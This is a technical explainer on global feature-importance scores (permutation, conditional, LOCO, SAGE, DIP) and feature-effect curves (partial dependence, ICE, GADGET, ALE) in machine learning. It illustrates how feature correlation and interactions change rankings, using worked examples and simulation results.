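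When features are correlated, permutation importance can be less reliable for other models than for linear regression on the same data. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 rows with ten features and a linear target, and gave two of the features, x1 and x2, a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance ranked the features correctly for the linear model. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked x1 and x2 above three other features with the same true weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. When all the features were independent, it ranked them correctly for all three models.

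The explanation method matters too. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, simulated the target x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features. They compared partial dependence with accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up changes in the prediction over short intervals and uses only rows that lie in each interval. They measured each curve against the one that the same method draws for the true function. The mean squared errors for x1, with curves estimated on held-out rows, were:

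| Model | Rows | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline model that allows pairwise interactions | 1,250 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| XGBoost | 1,250 | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

With 1,250 rows, replacing XGBoost with the spline model reduced the error in partial dependence by 97%, and keeping XGBoost but switching to ALE reduced the error by 84%. These reductions overlap, so the error can't be split cleanly into a part due to the model and a part due to the explanation. Much of it arose because partial dependence used XGBoost's predictions where there were no data, and those predictions were inaccurate. More data helped ALE far more than partial dependence, whose error was mostly systematic bias.

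The Bank of England experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. It shows that the ranking from a single fitted model can be a poor guide to the weights used to generate correlated data, but not that the ranking misdescribes the model. Applying the same four methods to the true function on the same correlated rows would show how much of the loss remains when the model is perfect.

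### Why some rankings cannot be stable

Even a perfect explanation method can give a different ranking each time someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
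- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof assumes that for two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model that attributes more to j and another that attributes more to k. This assumption is called the Rashomon property. The two models may be equally accurate.

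Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts either j or k first. If it puts j first, stability requires the same order for model B, but faithfulness to B requires k first, which is a contradiction. If it puts k first, the same contradiction arises for model A. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

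The proof is short because it relies on a strong assumption, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. The assumption holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither, since each then ranks higher in half of the runs. Conditional sampling doesn't help in that case, because the same symmetry applies to conditional scores. But the assumption can fail when one feature has a stronger effect. In the four-feature example, a linear regression on 1,000 rows would give x1 a weight near 2 and x4 a weight near 0, each with a standard error of about 0.1. Their order would almost never change, despite the correlation of 0.9.

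It is less clear how different two effects must be to prevent reversals in other models. In one of Caraker and colleagues' experiments, at a correlation of 0.9, 40% of comparisons between training runs still reversed the order of effects that differed by 0.5. In another, there were no reversals once the difference reached 0.2. In their lending simulations, the stated reason for refusing a loan changed between models in 20% of cases at a correlation of 0.3, in none at 0.5 to 0.7, and in 28% at 0.9. An analyst who needs to know whether a ranking is stable should therefore retrain the model several times instead of inferring stability from the correlations. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

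The property to give up depends on the explanation's purpose. A lender explaining a deployed model's decision can give up stability, because the other models that training might have produced had no part in that decision. A scientist who wants to learn about the data should usually give up completeness and accept ties. Keeping a fixed order without ties means giving up faithfulness, and for two interchangeable features that order will be wrong for half of the models that training might produce.

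### Remedies and what they give up

Cickovic and Serafino recommend putting related features into groups and reporting one score per group. In the four-feature example with x1 = x4 = 1, marginal and conditional sampling divide the credit between x1 and x4 differently, but the pair's score is 2 either way. If the groups are independent of one another, both kinds of sampling give the same Shapley values when these are calculated for whole groups.

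The group score no longer shows that the model ignores x4. It can also hide opposing contributions, such as the +3 and −2 in the suppressor example, which add up to 1. The data may not have clear groups either. If every feature is a mixture of the same twelve factors, any division is arbitrary. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* found that explanations of FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog, depended heavily on the choice of groups. It recommends comparing several groupings, since each one measures something different about the model.

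**Averaging over models.** Caraker and colleagues train the same kind of model many times from different random seeds and average each feature's SHAP importance. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, rankings from single models differed on 18.7% of comparisons between features in the same correlated group. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3.7%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model didn't help, because the differences come from training.

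If two features have nearly equal importance, averaging their scores over 25 models may not be enough to rank them reliably. To keep reversals in their ranking to 5%, you need about 2.71·σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the formula gives about 120 models. Average scores also describe what the training procedure tends to produce, so they can hide an unusual dependence in the one model in use.

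**Reporting instability.** With less computation, the analyst can retrain the model a few times, at least five in Caraker and colleagues' procedure, and test each pair of features. If the average difference between their scores is less than 1.96 standard errors, the analyst reports a tie. Scores averaged over several models also need this test, because two averages are almost never exactly equal. Reporting ties makes the explanation less specific. For example, a lender whose models alternate between income and the ratio of debt to income as the main reason for a refusal would have to name both.

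## Ranking features by what they add to prediction

A global importance score usually measures, with a single number, how much a feature helps a model predict the target. Permutation importance, LOCO, SAGE and related methods all compute it as a difference in loss. The loss L(Y, f(X)) measures the error of one prediction, such as the squared error (Y − f(X))². The analyst averages the loss over a set of test rows, makes a feature unavailable, averages the loss again, and takes the increase as the feature's score. The methods differ in how they make the feature unavailable, and this choice can reverse the ranking when features depend on one another.

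### Shuffling, resampling and refitting

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, keeps the trained model and scrambles one column of the test data:

1. Compute the model's average loss on the test rows.
2. Shuffle the values of feature Xj among the rows and leave the other columns alone.
3. Compute the same model's average loss on the altered rows, and subtract the first figure.
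4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

In symbols, the score is

E[L(Y, f(X̃j, X₋j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

where E is an average over the data, X₋j stands for all the features except Xj, and X̃j is the shuffled feature. In the four-feature example, f(x) = 2x1 + x2·x3, shuffling x1 changes each prediction by twice the difference between two independent draws. That difference has variance 2, so the squared loss rises by 4 × 2 = 8. Shuffling x2 changes the prediction by (x̃2 − x2)·x3, which adds 2 × 1 = 2.

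Conditional importance uses the same formula but draws X̃j from values that are plausible given the other features. Once x4 is known, x1 has a remaining variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the loss rises by 4 × 2 × 0.19 = 1.52. The scores for x2 and x3 are still 2 because neither depends on any other feature.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) deletes the column and trains a new model f₋j on the rest:

E[L(Y, f₋j(X₋j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

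Without x1, the best predictor is 1.8·x4 + x2·x3, and its loss is higher than the full model's by 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. Without x2, the best predictor is 2·x1, and its loss is higher than the full model's by the variance of x2·x3, so x2 has a score of 1.

These LOCO scores are exactly half the conditional ones. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that this holds for squared loss if the models are the best possible ones. The refitted model predicts the average of f over the plausible values of the missing feature. Conditional importance substitutes one of those values at random, and the resulting prediction varies around that average as much as the original prediction does, which doubles the mean squared difference. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that with other losses the two scores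 may differ by more than a constant factor.

Leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI) trains a model on Xj alone and measures how much lower its loss is than that of the best constant prediction. Here x1 scores 4, x4 scores 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, and x2 and x3 score 0.

SAGE, from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), applies Shapley values to the loss. Let v(S) be the reduction in loss from knowing the features in the set S instead of none. With d features, the score of Xj is

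Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain Xj. This equals the average contribution of Xj over all orders in which the features could arrive. With conditional sampling, x1 contributes 4 if it arrives before x4 and 0.76 if it arrives after, which averages to 2.38. For x4 the contributions are 3.24 and 0, or 1.62 on average. Since x2 contributes 1 if x3 is already there and nothing otherwise, it scores 0.5. An exact calculation needs all 2^d sets, so software samples random orders instead.

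| Score under squared loss | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.52 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LOCI | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.24 |
| SAGE, conditional sampling | 2.38 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| SAGE, marginal sampling | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Permutation importance ranks x1 far above x2 and x3, while conditional importance and LOCO rank it below them. Both rankings are correct. If a fault scrambled the x1 values going into the deployed model, the error would rise by 8, more than if it scrambled any other feature. If the model's owner stopped collecting x1 and trained a new model without it, the error would rise by only 0.76, because x4 is a good substitute for x1, whereas x2 has no substitute in the data.

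The feature x4 has a correlation of 0.73 with Y but scores 0 in the first three rows. The formula doesn't contain x4, so replacing its values can't change a prediction. LOCO gives 0 for a different reason, which is that x1 is still in the data and x4 has no information about Y that x1 lacks. LOCI does pick up the correlation. It gives x4 a score of 3.24, which is 54% of the variance of Y, and that share equals the square of x4's correlation with Y.

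### What zero and non-zero scores establish

People often use these scores to learn about the data through the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains which conclusions each score supports. In its opening example, a data scientist trains a random forest on 731 days of bike rentals. The model explains 90% of the variance on test data, but permutation importance and LOCO rank the leading features differently, and she doesn't know which ranking to believe.

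In the condensed version of their rules below, "optimal" means that no model has a lower expected loss. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Score | If it is not zero | If it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The feature is associated with the target, provided it is independent of the other features once the target is known | No association, provided the feature is also independent of the others overall and the model is optimal for cross-entropy |
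| Conditional | The feature is associated with the target given all the others, whatever the model | No association given the others, if the model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| LOCO | Association given all the others, if both models are optimal for squared loss or cross-entropy | No association given the others, if both are optimal for cross-entropy |
| LOCI | Association with the target, if the model is optimal for either loss | No association, if it is optimal for cross-entropy |
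| SAGE, conditional sampling | Association given at least one set of other features (possibly none), if the model is optimal for either loss | No association given any such set, if it is optimal for cross-entropy |

The right-hand column requires cross-entropy because squared loss misses features that affect only the spread of the outcomes.

Conditional importance has the strongest guarantee in the middle column. A non-zero score means that the feature adds information about the target beyond what the other features provide. If it added none, replacing its values with draws from its distribution given the other features would leave the joint distribution of features and target unchanged, so the average loss would stay the same for any model, however bad. The guarantee assumes that the analyst can draw from the exact conditional distribution, but in practice the analyst has only an estimate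 of it.

Permutation importance lacks this guarantee, and Ewald and colleagues give a counterexample. Let Y and X1 be independent standard normal variables, let X2 be an exact copy of X1, and let the model be f(x) = x1 − x2. On the original data the model always predicts 0, so its mean squared error is the variance of Y, which is 1. Shuffling x1 changes the prediction error to Y − x̃1 + x2, where x̃1 is the shuffled value. These three terms are independent and each has variance 1, so the mean squared error rises to 3. X1 therefore has a permutation importance of 2, although it is independent of Y.

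A model like this can arise in ordinary training. In a simulation with 10,000 rows, Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with pairwise interactions to data in which x2 was almost a copy of x1 and neither was related to the target. The model explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, yet it contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. This term was close to zero on real rows, where x1 and x2 were nearly equal, but permutation importance marked both features as relevant because of it.

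Even when features are independent of one another, a feature can have a large permutation importance without being associated with Y on its own. This is true of both coin flips in the XOR example. Each flip determines the other once Y is known, which violates the condition in the table.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute that permutation importance measures plain association. They argue that a model that has learned the relationship well doesn't use a feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that feature has no effect. On this view, the score measures association given the other features. The four-feature example supports this, since x4 is associated with Y but scores 0. But their argument assumes that the trained model is close to the best possible one and that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes the counterexample with the copy. The 0.36x1 − 0.36x2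 term shows that a model can be nearly perfect on real rows and still be wrong on shuffled ones. A high permutation score for a feature with a near-copy in the table is therefore weak evidence of association, whether plain or given the other features.

They also object that SAGE with conditional sampling credits features such as x4 only because they are correlated with a useful one. They propose that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature is independent of the target given all the others. This rule suits a scientist looking for the smallest set of informative variables, but not a doctor who wants to know which of several tests could be used alone. The doctor could use LOCI, which directly measures how well each feature predicts by itself.

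### Ten mechanisms with known answers

Raskutti and colleagues tested these differences in a simulation of ten data-generating mechanisms. Each mechanism has 18 features, of which six follow a designed structure and twelve are independent noise. The mechanisms include a linear one, squares, products of pairs, near-duplicate pairs, and chains in which one feature influences the next. They drew seven datasets for each mechanism at 50, 500 and 5,000 rows. For each method and each definition of irrelevance, they computed the share of total importance assigned to irrelevant features. The results below are for a continuous target and 500 rows.

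Correlation, the lasso and the generalized covariance measure (GCM) all missed features with quadratic effects, while LOCO and permutation importance found them. The GCM tests whether the part of a feature that the other features can't predict is correlated with the part of the target that they can't predict. A U-shaped effect leaves that correlation at zero.

**Products.** Correlation and the lasso failed again, and this time LOCO and GCM failed as well. Permutation importance succeeded.

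Each near-duplicate pair consisted of a feature z and a copy of z with a little noise added, and the target depended on 3 times their average. Permutation importance scored both features in a pair highly, while LOCO gave almost no importance to any feature.

**Mediated chains.** In each of two chains, only the last of three features affected the target directly. SAGE did worse here than any other method because it credits the early features in orderings where they are added before the last one.

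LOCO failed on products and on duplicates for different reasons. With a perfect model, dropping one factor of a product in this simulation would raise the squared loss by 9, an increase that is easy to see. But LOCO had to use gradient-boosting models trained on 350 rows, and these did not learn the products. Raskutti and colleagues avoided this problem with permutation importance by applying it to the true function, and every noise feature scored exactly zero. The comparison therefore shows what permutation importance can recover from a perfect model, but shows little about how well it would work with a trained one.

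A better model wouldn't help with near-duplicates. If the copy's noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, dropping one member of a pair would raise the loss by about 0.02, while dropping both would raise it by 9. Chance differences between two trained models can easily exceed 0.02, which is why the twelve noise features had scores of a similar size. The same thing happens in the four-feature example as the correlation ρ between x1 and x4 grows. The LOCO score of x1 is 4(1 − ρ²), so it falls from 0.76 at a correlation of 0.9 to 0.08 at 0.99, while its permutation importance stays at 8. The remedy is to delete all the similar features together, a variant called leave-one-group-out.

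MinShap, a recent method, changes how SAGE combines the contributions by taking the smallest one over all sets of other features instead of the average. This solved the problem with the chains, where the early features now scored zero. But every feature in the products also scored zero, because a factor contributes nothing without its partner. The same happened to every feature when Raskutti and colleagues applied MinShap to 300 molecular measurements from 461 tumours. Half of those measurements had a correlation of at least 0.72 with another measurement in the set.

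### Splitting a score into its sources

A low LOCO score can mean that a feature is useless or that other features could replace it, and a high score may come entirely from an interaction. König and colleagues developed a decomposition called DIP (disentangling interactions and dependencies) to tell these cases apart. It applies to squared loss and treats the feature as one group and all the others as a second.

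Suppose f* is the best predictor of Y. DIP approximates it as closely as possible by a sum g1 + g2, where g1 depends only on the feature and g2 only on the rest. What remains, h = f* − g1 − g2, is the interaction between the two groups. The LOCO score is then

v(j) + Var(h) − D

where v(j) is the feature's contribution on its own, which is its LOCI score, and Var(h) is the extra accuracy due to the interaction. The term D for dependencies is the variance of g1 that the other features can predict, plus the variance of g2 that the feature can predict, plus twice the covariance of g1 and g2. König and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique under mild conditions. For the four-feature example it gives:

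| Feature | On its own | Interactions | Dependencies | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 0 | −3.24 | 0.76 |
| x2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| x4 | 3.24 | 0 | −3.24 | 0 |

So x1 ranks below x2 because of its overlap with x4, and x2 gets its whole score from working together with x3.

Dependence between features can also raise a score. In one of König and colleagues' examples, homework adds 4 points to an exam result and a review session adds 2, but most students who do their homework skip the session. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because students who attend gain 2 points but are less likely to have done the homework, and the two effects cancel out on average. Attendance does improve the prediction once homework is known, so it gets a LOCO score of 0.75 even though the two features don't interact.

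On a dataset of 6,496 wines, citric acidity had a LOCO score near zero. DIP showed that it was one of the best single predictors of quality, but that the other features, mainly volatile acidity, could replace it. Residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores but predicted little on its own. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each hides the other's effect unless the model includes both.

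The decomposition needs only three additional model fits per feature. It groups all the other features together, so it doesn't identify which of them a feature interacts with. König and colleagues therefore also ran it on pairs. The accuracy of its interaction estimate depends on the trained model. If the model fails to learn a product of two features, the decomposition will show no interaction from that product.

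### Uncertainty and software

How to measure a score's uncertainty depends on what the score is meant to describe. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature's importance to one trained model, to a learning algorithm, and in the process that generated the data. For one trained model, the analyst can measure the increase in loss on each row of the test set and test whether the increases are larger than chance would produce. The rows must be new to the model. Ewald and colleagues warn that on training data even random noise can look important, because an overfitted model relies on it.

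To rank features for a learning algorithm, the analyst trains the model on many random subsets of the data and scores each version. Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation of 10 to 15 such repetitions for permutation importance. Because the subsets overlap, the scores resemble one another more than independent scores would, and an ordinary confidence interval is far too narrow. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio widens the interval, but its coverage is still imperfect. To learn about the data, the analyst also needs a model close to the best possible one, often a combination of several kinds of model. According to work that Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite, averaging the combined models' predictions and scoring the result is generally better than averaging the models' separate scores.

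LOCO is prone to false positives. In the experiments in *AICO* (2025), it marked irrelevant features as significant much more often than the other tests did, possibly because two separately trained models differ by chance even when the deleted feature is useless. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with the target 2x1 + x3 plus noise, where x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, and x4 is unrelated to everything. With a random forest, the LOCO test gave x4 a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³, after a correction for testing four features.

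The likely cause is a default setting that makes the forest consider two randomly chosen features at each split if it has four, but only one if it has three. The forest therefore becomes less accurate whichever feature the analyst deletes. Hooker and Mentch describe a variant that avoids this by shuffling the column and retraining, so that both models have the same number of features. On the same simulated data, a test based on conditional importance gave p-values of 0.40 for x4 and 0.11 for x2, correctly providing no evidence that either adds anything.

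Testing many features produces false positives even if each test is sound. At the usual 5% threshold, about 15 of 300 irrelevant features will pass. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which suits a study meant to confirm a finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass, and is often enough for exploration.

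The most accessible software, the Python library scikit-learn, offers permutation importance for any model, but not conditional importance or LOCO. Also in Python, fippy adds conditional importance and both versions of SAGE, with simple confidence intervals, and dipd computes the DIP decomposition. In R, xplainfi covers permutation and conditional importance, LOCO, LOCI and SAGE, along with the tests and corrections described above. The R package vimp computes LOCO and LOCI with confidence intervals, using an automatically chosen combination of models.

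## Drawing how predictions change with one feature

A curve that plots the model's prediction against the values of one feature can show whether raising that feature raises or lowers the prediction, and whether the effect levels off. An importance score doesn't show either of these. The methods for drawing such curves differ in what they do with the other features.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence, which Friedman (2001) introduced in *Greedy function approximation*, averages over the other features:

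1. Choose a grid of values for feature Xj, such as 25 quantiles of the data.
2. Enter the first grid value, v, for Xj in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Average the model's predictions over all the rows.
4. Repeat for the other grid values and join the points.

With n rows, the height of the curve at v is

PDj(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, x₋j⁽ⁱ⁾)

where x₋j⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the values of the other features in row i.

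In the four-feature example, f(x) = 2x1 + x2·x3, setting x1 to v gives an average prediction of 2v plus the average of x2·x3, which is close to zero. The curve for x1 is therefore a line with slope 2. Setting x2 to v gives the average of 2x1 plus v times the average of x3. Both averages are close to zero, so the curve for x2 is flat. The curve for x3 is flat for the same reason, and the curve for x4 is flat too. Someone who saw only these four curves would wrongly conclude that the model uses only x1.

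### One curve for each row

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each row instead of the average. The individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for row i plots f(v, x₋j⁽ⁱ⁾) at every grid value v, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

For x2, each ICE curve is the line 2x1 + v·x3, whose slope is that row's value of x3. The line rises for a row with x3 = 1.5 and falls just as steeply for one with x3 = −1.5. About half the lines rise and half fall, so their average is flat. For x4, every line is flat. ICE curves can therefore distinguish a feature the model ignores from one whose effects cancel.

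The ICE curves for x1 are parallel lines with slope 2. Parallel curves mean that changing the feature has the same effect in every row, so it doesn't interact with any other feature. A partial dependence curve can't show this, because parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average.

Goldstein and colleagues also explained a random forest that predicts home prices in districts of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with a slight decline. The ICE curves started at very different heights, which made their slopes hard to compare, so the researchers shifted each curve to start at zero. The shifted curves showed that the predicted price rose with age in some districts and fell in others, and that the total effects differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices. The researchers then coloured the curves by number of rooms and found that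 age tended to raise the predicted price where homes had more rooms than the median, and to lower it where they had fewer.

Here the analysts had to choose which second feature to colour by. Guessing the right one is much harder when there are dozens of features and several interactions.

### Splitting the data into regions

GADGET, a method from Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, searches for the interacting features automatically. It divides the data into regions where the ICE curves are nearly parallel, and then draws an average curve for each region:

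1. Compute the ICE curve of every row and subtract the curve's own mean. Any differences that remain between the curves are due to interactions.
2. Measure the heterogeneity, which is the squared distance between each centred curve and their average, summed over all rows and grid values.
3. Try splitting the data at every value of every candidate feature. Keep the split that leaves the least heterogeneity in the two parts combined.
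4. Repeat within each part until more splits gain little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on a function in which x1 has a slope of 3 when x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. They trained a neural network on 500 rows with independent features. The overall partial dependence curve for x1 was almost flat. GADGET split the data at x3 = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity for x1 and left a rising curve and a falling curve.

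Splitting the data works less well for the product x2·x3 in the four-feature example, because the slope for x2 changes gradually with x3. The best single split, at x3 = 0, gives average slopes of 0.80 and −0.80 and removes only 64% of the heterogeneity for x2. Two more splits, near x3 = −0.98 and x3 = 0.98, give four regions with average slopes of −1.51, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.51, and raise the share removed to 88%. Adding up the single-feature curves reproduces 80% of the variance in the predictions for the undivided data, 93% with two regions and 98% with four.

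Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits remove all the heterogeneity, provided the features available for splitting include every feature that interacts with the features of interest. But many small regions are hard to interpret, so the analyst must decide when to stop splitting. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a method that builds such regions into the model itself and accepts a split only if it reduces heterogeneity by at least 5% and leaves at least ten training rows on each side.

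An earlier method, REPID, finds separate regions for each feature of interest, whereas GADGET can find one set of regions that works for several features at once. *GRANITE* (2026) fits both into a more general framework that looks for regions where different explanations agree. GADGET also works with ALE and Shapley values. Shapley values divide an interaction between the features involved, so in the test above they gave x1 half the slope that partial dependence gave it in each region.

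Some heterogeneity comes from noise or correlated features rather than a real interaction. To screen it out, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the target, retrain the model and measure the heterogeneity again, repeating this many times. They search for regions only among features whose heterogeneity in the original model is larger than models trained on shuffled targets would produce.

### Accumulated local effects

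Partial dependence and ICE curves use marginal sampling, so when features are dependent, they rely on predictions far from the data. One possible remedy is conditional sampling, which averages predictions only over rows where Xj is already close to v. But, as before, this gives x4 a slope of 1.8 because x4 is correlated with x1.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, avoids both problems by averaging changes in the prediction. ALE works as follows:

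1. Divide the range of Xj into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each. Call their edges z0, z1, …, zK.
2. For each row in interval k, compute the prediction with Xj at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, keeping the row's own values for the other features. Subtract the second from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. To find the height at v, add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains v.
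5. Shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

In symbols, if k(v) is the interval that contains v and nk is the number of rows in interval k, the height before the final shift is

Σk≤k(v) (1/nk) Σi in interval k [f(zk, x₋j⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zk−1, x₋j⁽ⁱ⁾)]

The two predictions in each difference share the same values for the other features, so the separate effects of those features cancel. For x4, every difference is zero and the curve is flat, as it should be. The curve for x1 has slope 2. The curves for x2 and x3 are still flat, because x3 averages to zero in every interval of x2, and x2 averages to zero in every interval of x3. ALE addresses dependence between features, but it doesn't reveal an interaction whose effects cancel. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) extends ALE-based importance scores with a "total effect" that includes interactions.

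Apley compared the methods using a regression tree with 100 end points, fitted to 200 rows in which x1 and x2 were almost equal and the target was x1 + x2². The partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values because they included predictions from regions with no data. The ALE curves stayed close to the true shapes, a line for x1 and a parabola for x2. ALE is also faster because it needs only two predictions per row, however many intervals it uses. Partial dependence needs one prediction per row for each grid value, so a grid of 50 requires 25 times as many.

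Partial dependence can be accurate even when features are correlated, provided the formula also holds away from the data. Under that condition, partial dependence and ALE both recover any additive function exactly. In the four-feature example, partial dependence gives the right curves for x1 and x4 despite their correlation of 0.9. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* warns that partial dependence "cannot be trusted" when features are correlated, which is a sensible precaution with trained models.

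If the features that interact also depend on each other, ALE and partial dependence differ even for a perfect formula. Suppose x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.5. Rows with a high x2 then tend to have a high x3, so raising x2 further usually raises their predictions. Rows with a low x2 tend to have a low x3, so lowering x2 further usually raises theirs. ALE therefore gives the U-shaped curve 0.25(x2² − 1), while the partial dependence curve stays flat. (The formula printed in the 2016 paper is twice as large as its own definition implies.) Apley considers it largely academic which curve is right, because no single-feature curve should be read on its own when there is a strong interaction.

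### Which rows to draw the curves from

Effect curves, unlike permutation importance, don't use the target, so there is less reason to draw them from rows the model hasn't seen. Heiß and colleagues compared curves drawn from the training rows, from a held-out fifth of the data, and by cross-validation. In cross-validation, the analyst trains five models, each on a different four-fifths of the data, draws a curve for each from the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves.

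Using the training rows caused no noticeable bias in the simulations, even when the model was overfitted, and having more rows often helped. In the simulation of XGBoost with 1,250 rows and two correlated features, switching from held-out to training rows reduced the ALE error from 0.047 to 0.016. The partial dependence error fell only from 0.30 to 0.28.

ALE is more sensitive because each of its averages uses only the rows in one interval. With n rows, the random error in a partial dependence curve is proportional to 1/n. For ALE with K intervals, it is roughly proportional to K/n, so adding intervals makes the curve noisier. For both methods, this part of the error disappears if the feature has no interactions in the model and the curves are centred. Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models because it averages out some of the differences between training runs.

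### The best additive summary

A set of single-feature curves can't represent an interaction, but when the features are independent, partial dependence curves represent everything else. By the theorem from Selbæk and Hammer, no additive function then comes closer to the model in mean squared error than the sum of these curves,

g(x) = average prediction + Σj cj(xj)

where cj is the partial dependence curve of feature j, shifted to have mean zero.

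The proof has two steps. First, when the features are independent, averaging over all rows with Xj set to v gives the same result as averaging over only the rows where Xj is v, so the centred curves are the single-feature functions of Hoeffding's decomposition. Second, the interactions that g leaves out are uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, so changing any of the curves can only increase the error.

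The additive share, the fraction of the predictions' variance that g reproduces, is therefore straightforward to estimate:

1. Draw a partial dependence curve for every feature from the training rows, and centre it.
2. For each held-out row, read off each curve at the row's value of that feature. Add up the readings and the average prediction.
3. Divide the mean squared difference between these sums and the model's predictions by the variance of the predictions, and subtract the result from 1.

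In the four-feature example, g(x) = 2x1, which gives the same additive share of 0.80 as before.

For a classifier, the result depends on the scale of the output. Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability. Selbæk and Hammer use probabilities because a group of decision trees can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. Capping the log-odds at an arbitrary limit can ruin the estimate. They obtained an additive share of −2.11 on one dataset where 60% of the predictions were at the limit.

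When features are dependent, the additive share is no longer an upper limit and can even be negative. The table shows this for two simple functions of normal features with mean 0 and variance 1. It gives the share of variance that each sum of curves reproduces. A negative share means that the sum does worse than always predicting the average. The SHAP curve shows a feature's average Shapley value, computed with marginal sampling, at each value of the feature.

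| Function and correlation | Partial dependence | ALE | SHAP | Best possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2·x3, correlation 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| (x2 − x3)², correlation 0.9 | −89.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.003 |

In the second row, the function measures how far apart two features are, and the two are nearly always close, like the readings of two thermometers in the same room. When x2 = 2, x3 is usually close to 1.8 and the average prediction is 0.23. Partial dependence combines x2 = 2 with every value of x3 in the data and gives 5. The function is exact everywhere, so poor extrapolation did not cause this error. ALE and SHAP come much closer but are still worse than no explanation.

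### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer use the same calculation to compare explanation methods. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, the sum of its feature effects should roughly match the model's predictions on new rows. They tested this on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, using random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines (which base a prediction on the row's similarity to selected training rows).

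Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves. SHAP and LIME give each row its own list of contributions, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the rows into 20 bins by the feature's value and averaged its contributions within each bin. They then added up the curves without adjusting them. In a second version, they first multiplied each curve by a weight chosen by least squares to match the model's predictions on the training rows. The average shares of variance reproduced on the real datasets were:

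| Method | Curves added up as they are | Curves reweighted first |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Without reweighting, SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. The difference between ALE and partial dependence could easily be due to chance. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a fourteenth dataset, on which the partial dependence curves for one support vector machine were so poor that they dominated every average. Including it would have lowered the average for partial dependence even further.

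On the five synthetic designs with independent features, the order reversed and partial dependence beat SHAP every time, though only by 0.005 on average. The theorem predicts this, because when features are independent, the average Shapley value at a given feature value equals the partial dependence curve at that value. Binning SHAP values is therefore a noisier way to estimate the same curve.

The SHAP curve and the partial dependence curve differ when features are dependent. For example, suppose a model includes the product x2·x3, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. SHAP credits each feature with half of the product, apart from a constant. In rows with a high x2, x3 is usually high too, so the average credit for x2 is positive. The SHAP curve therefore has a U shape that partial dependence misses, because binning averages over feature values that occur together in the data.

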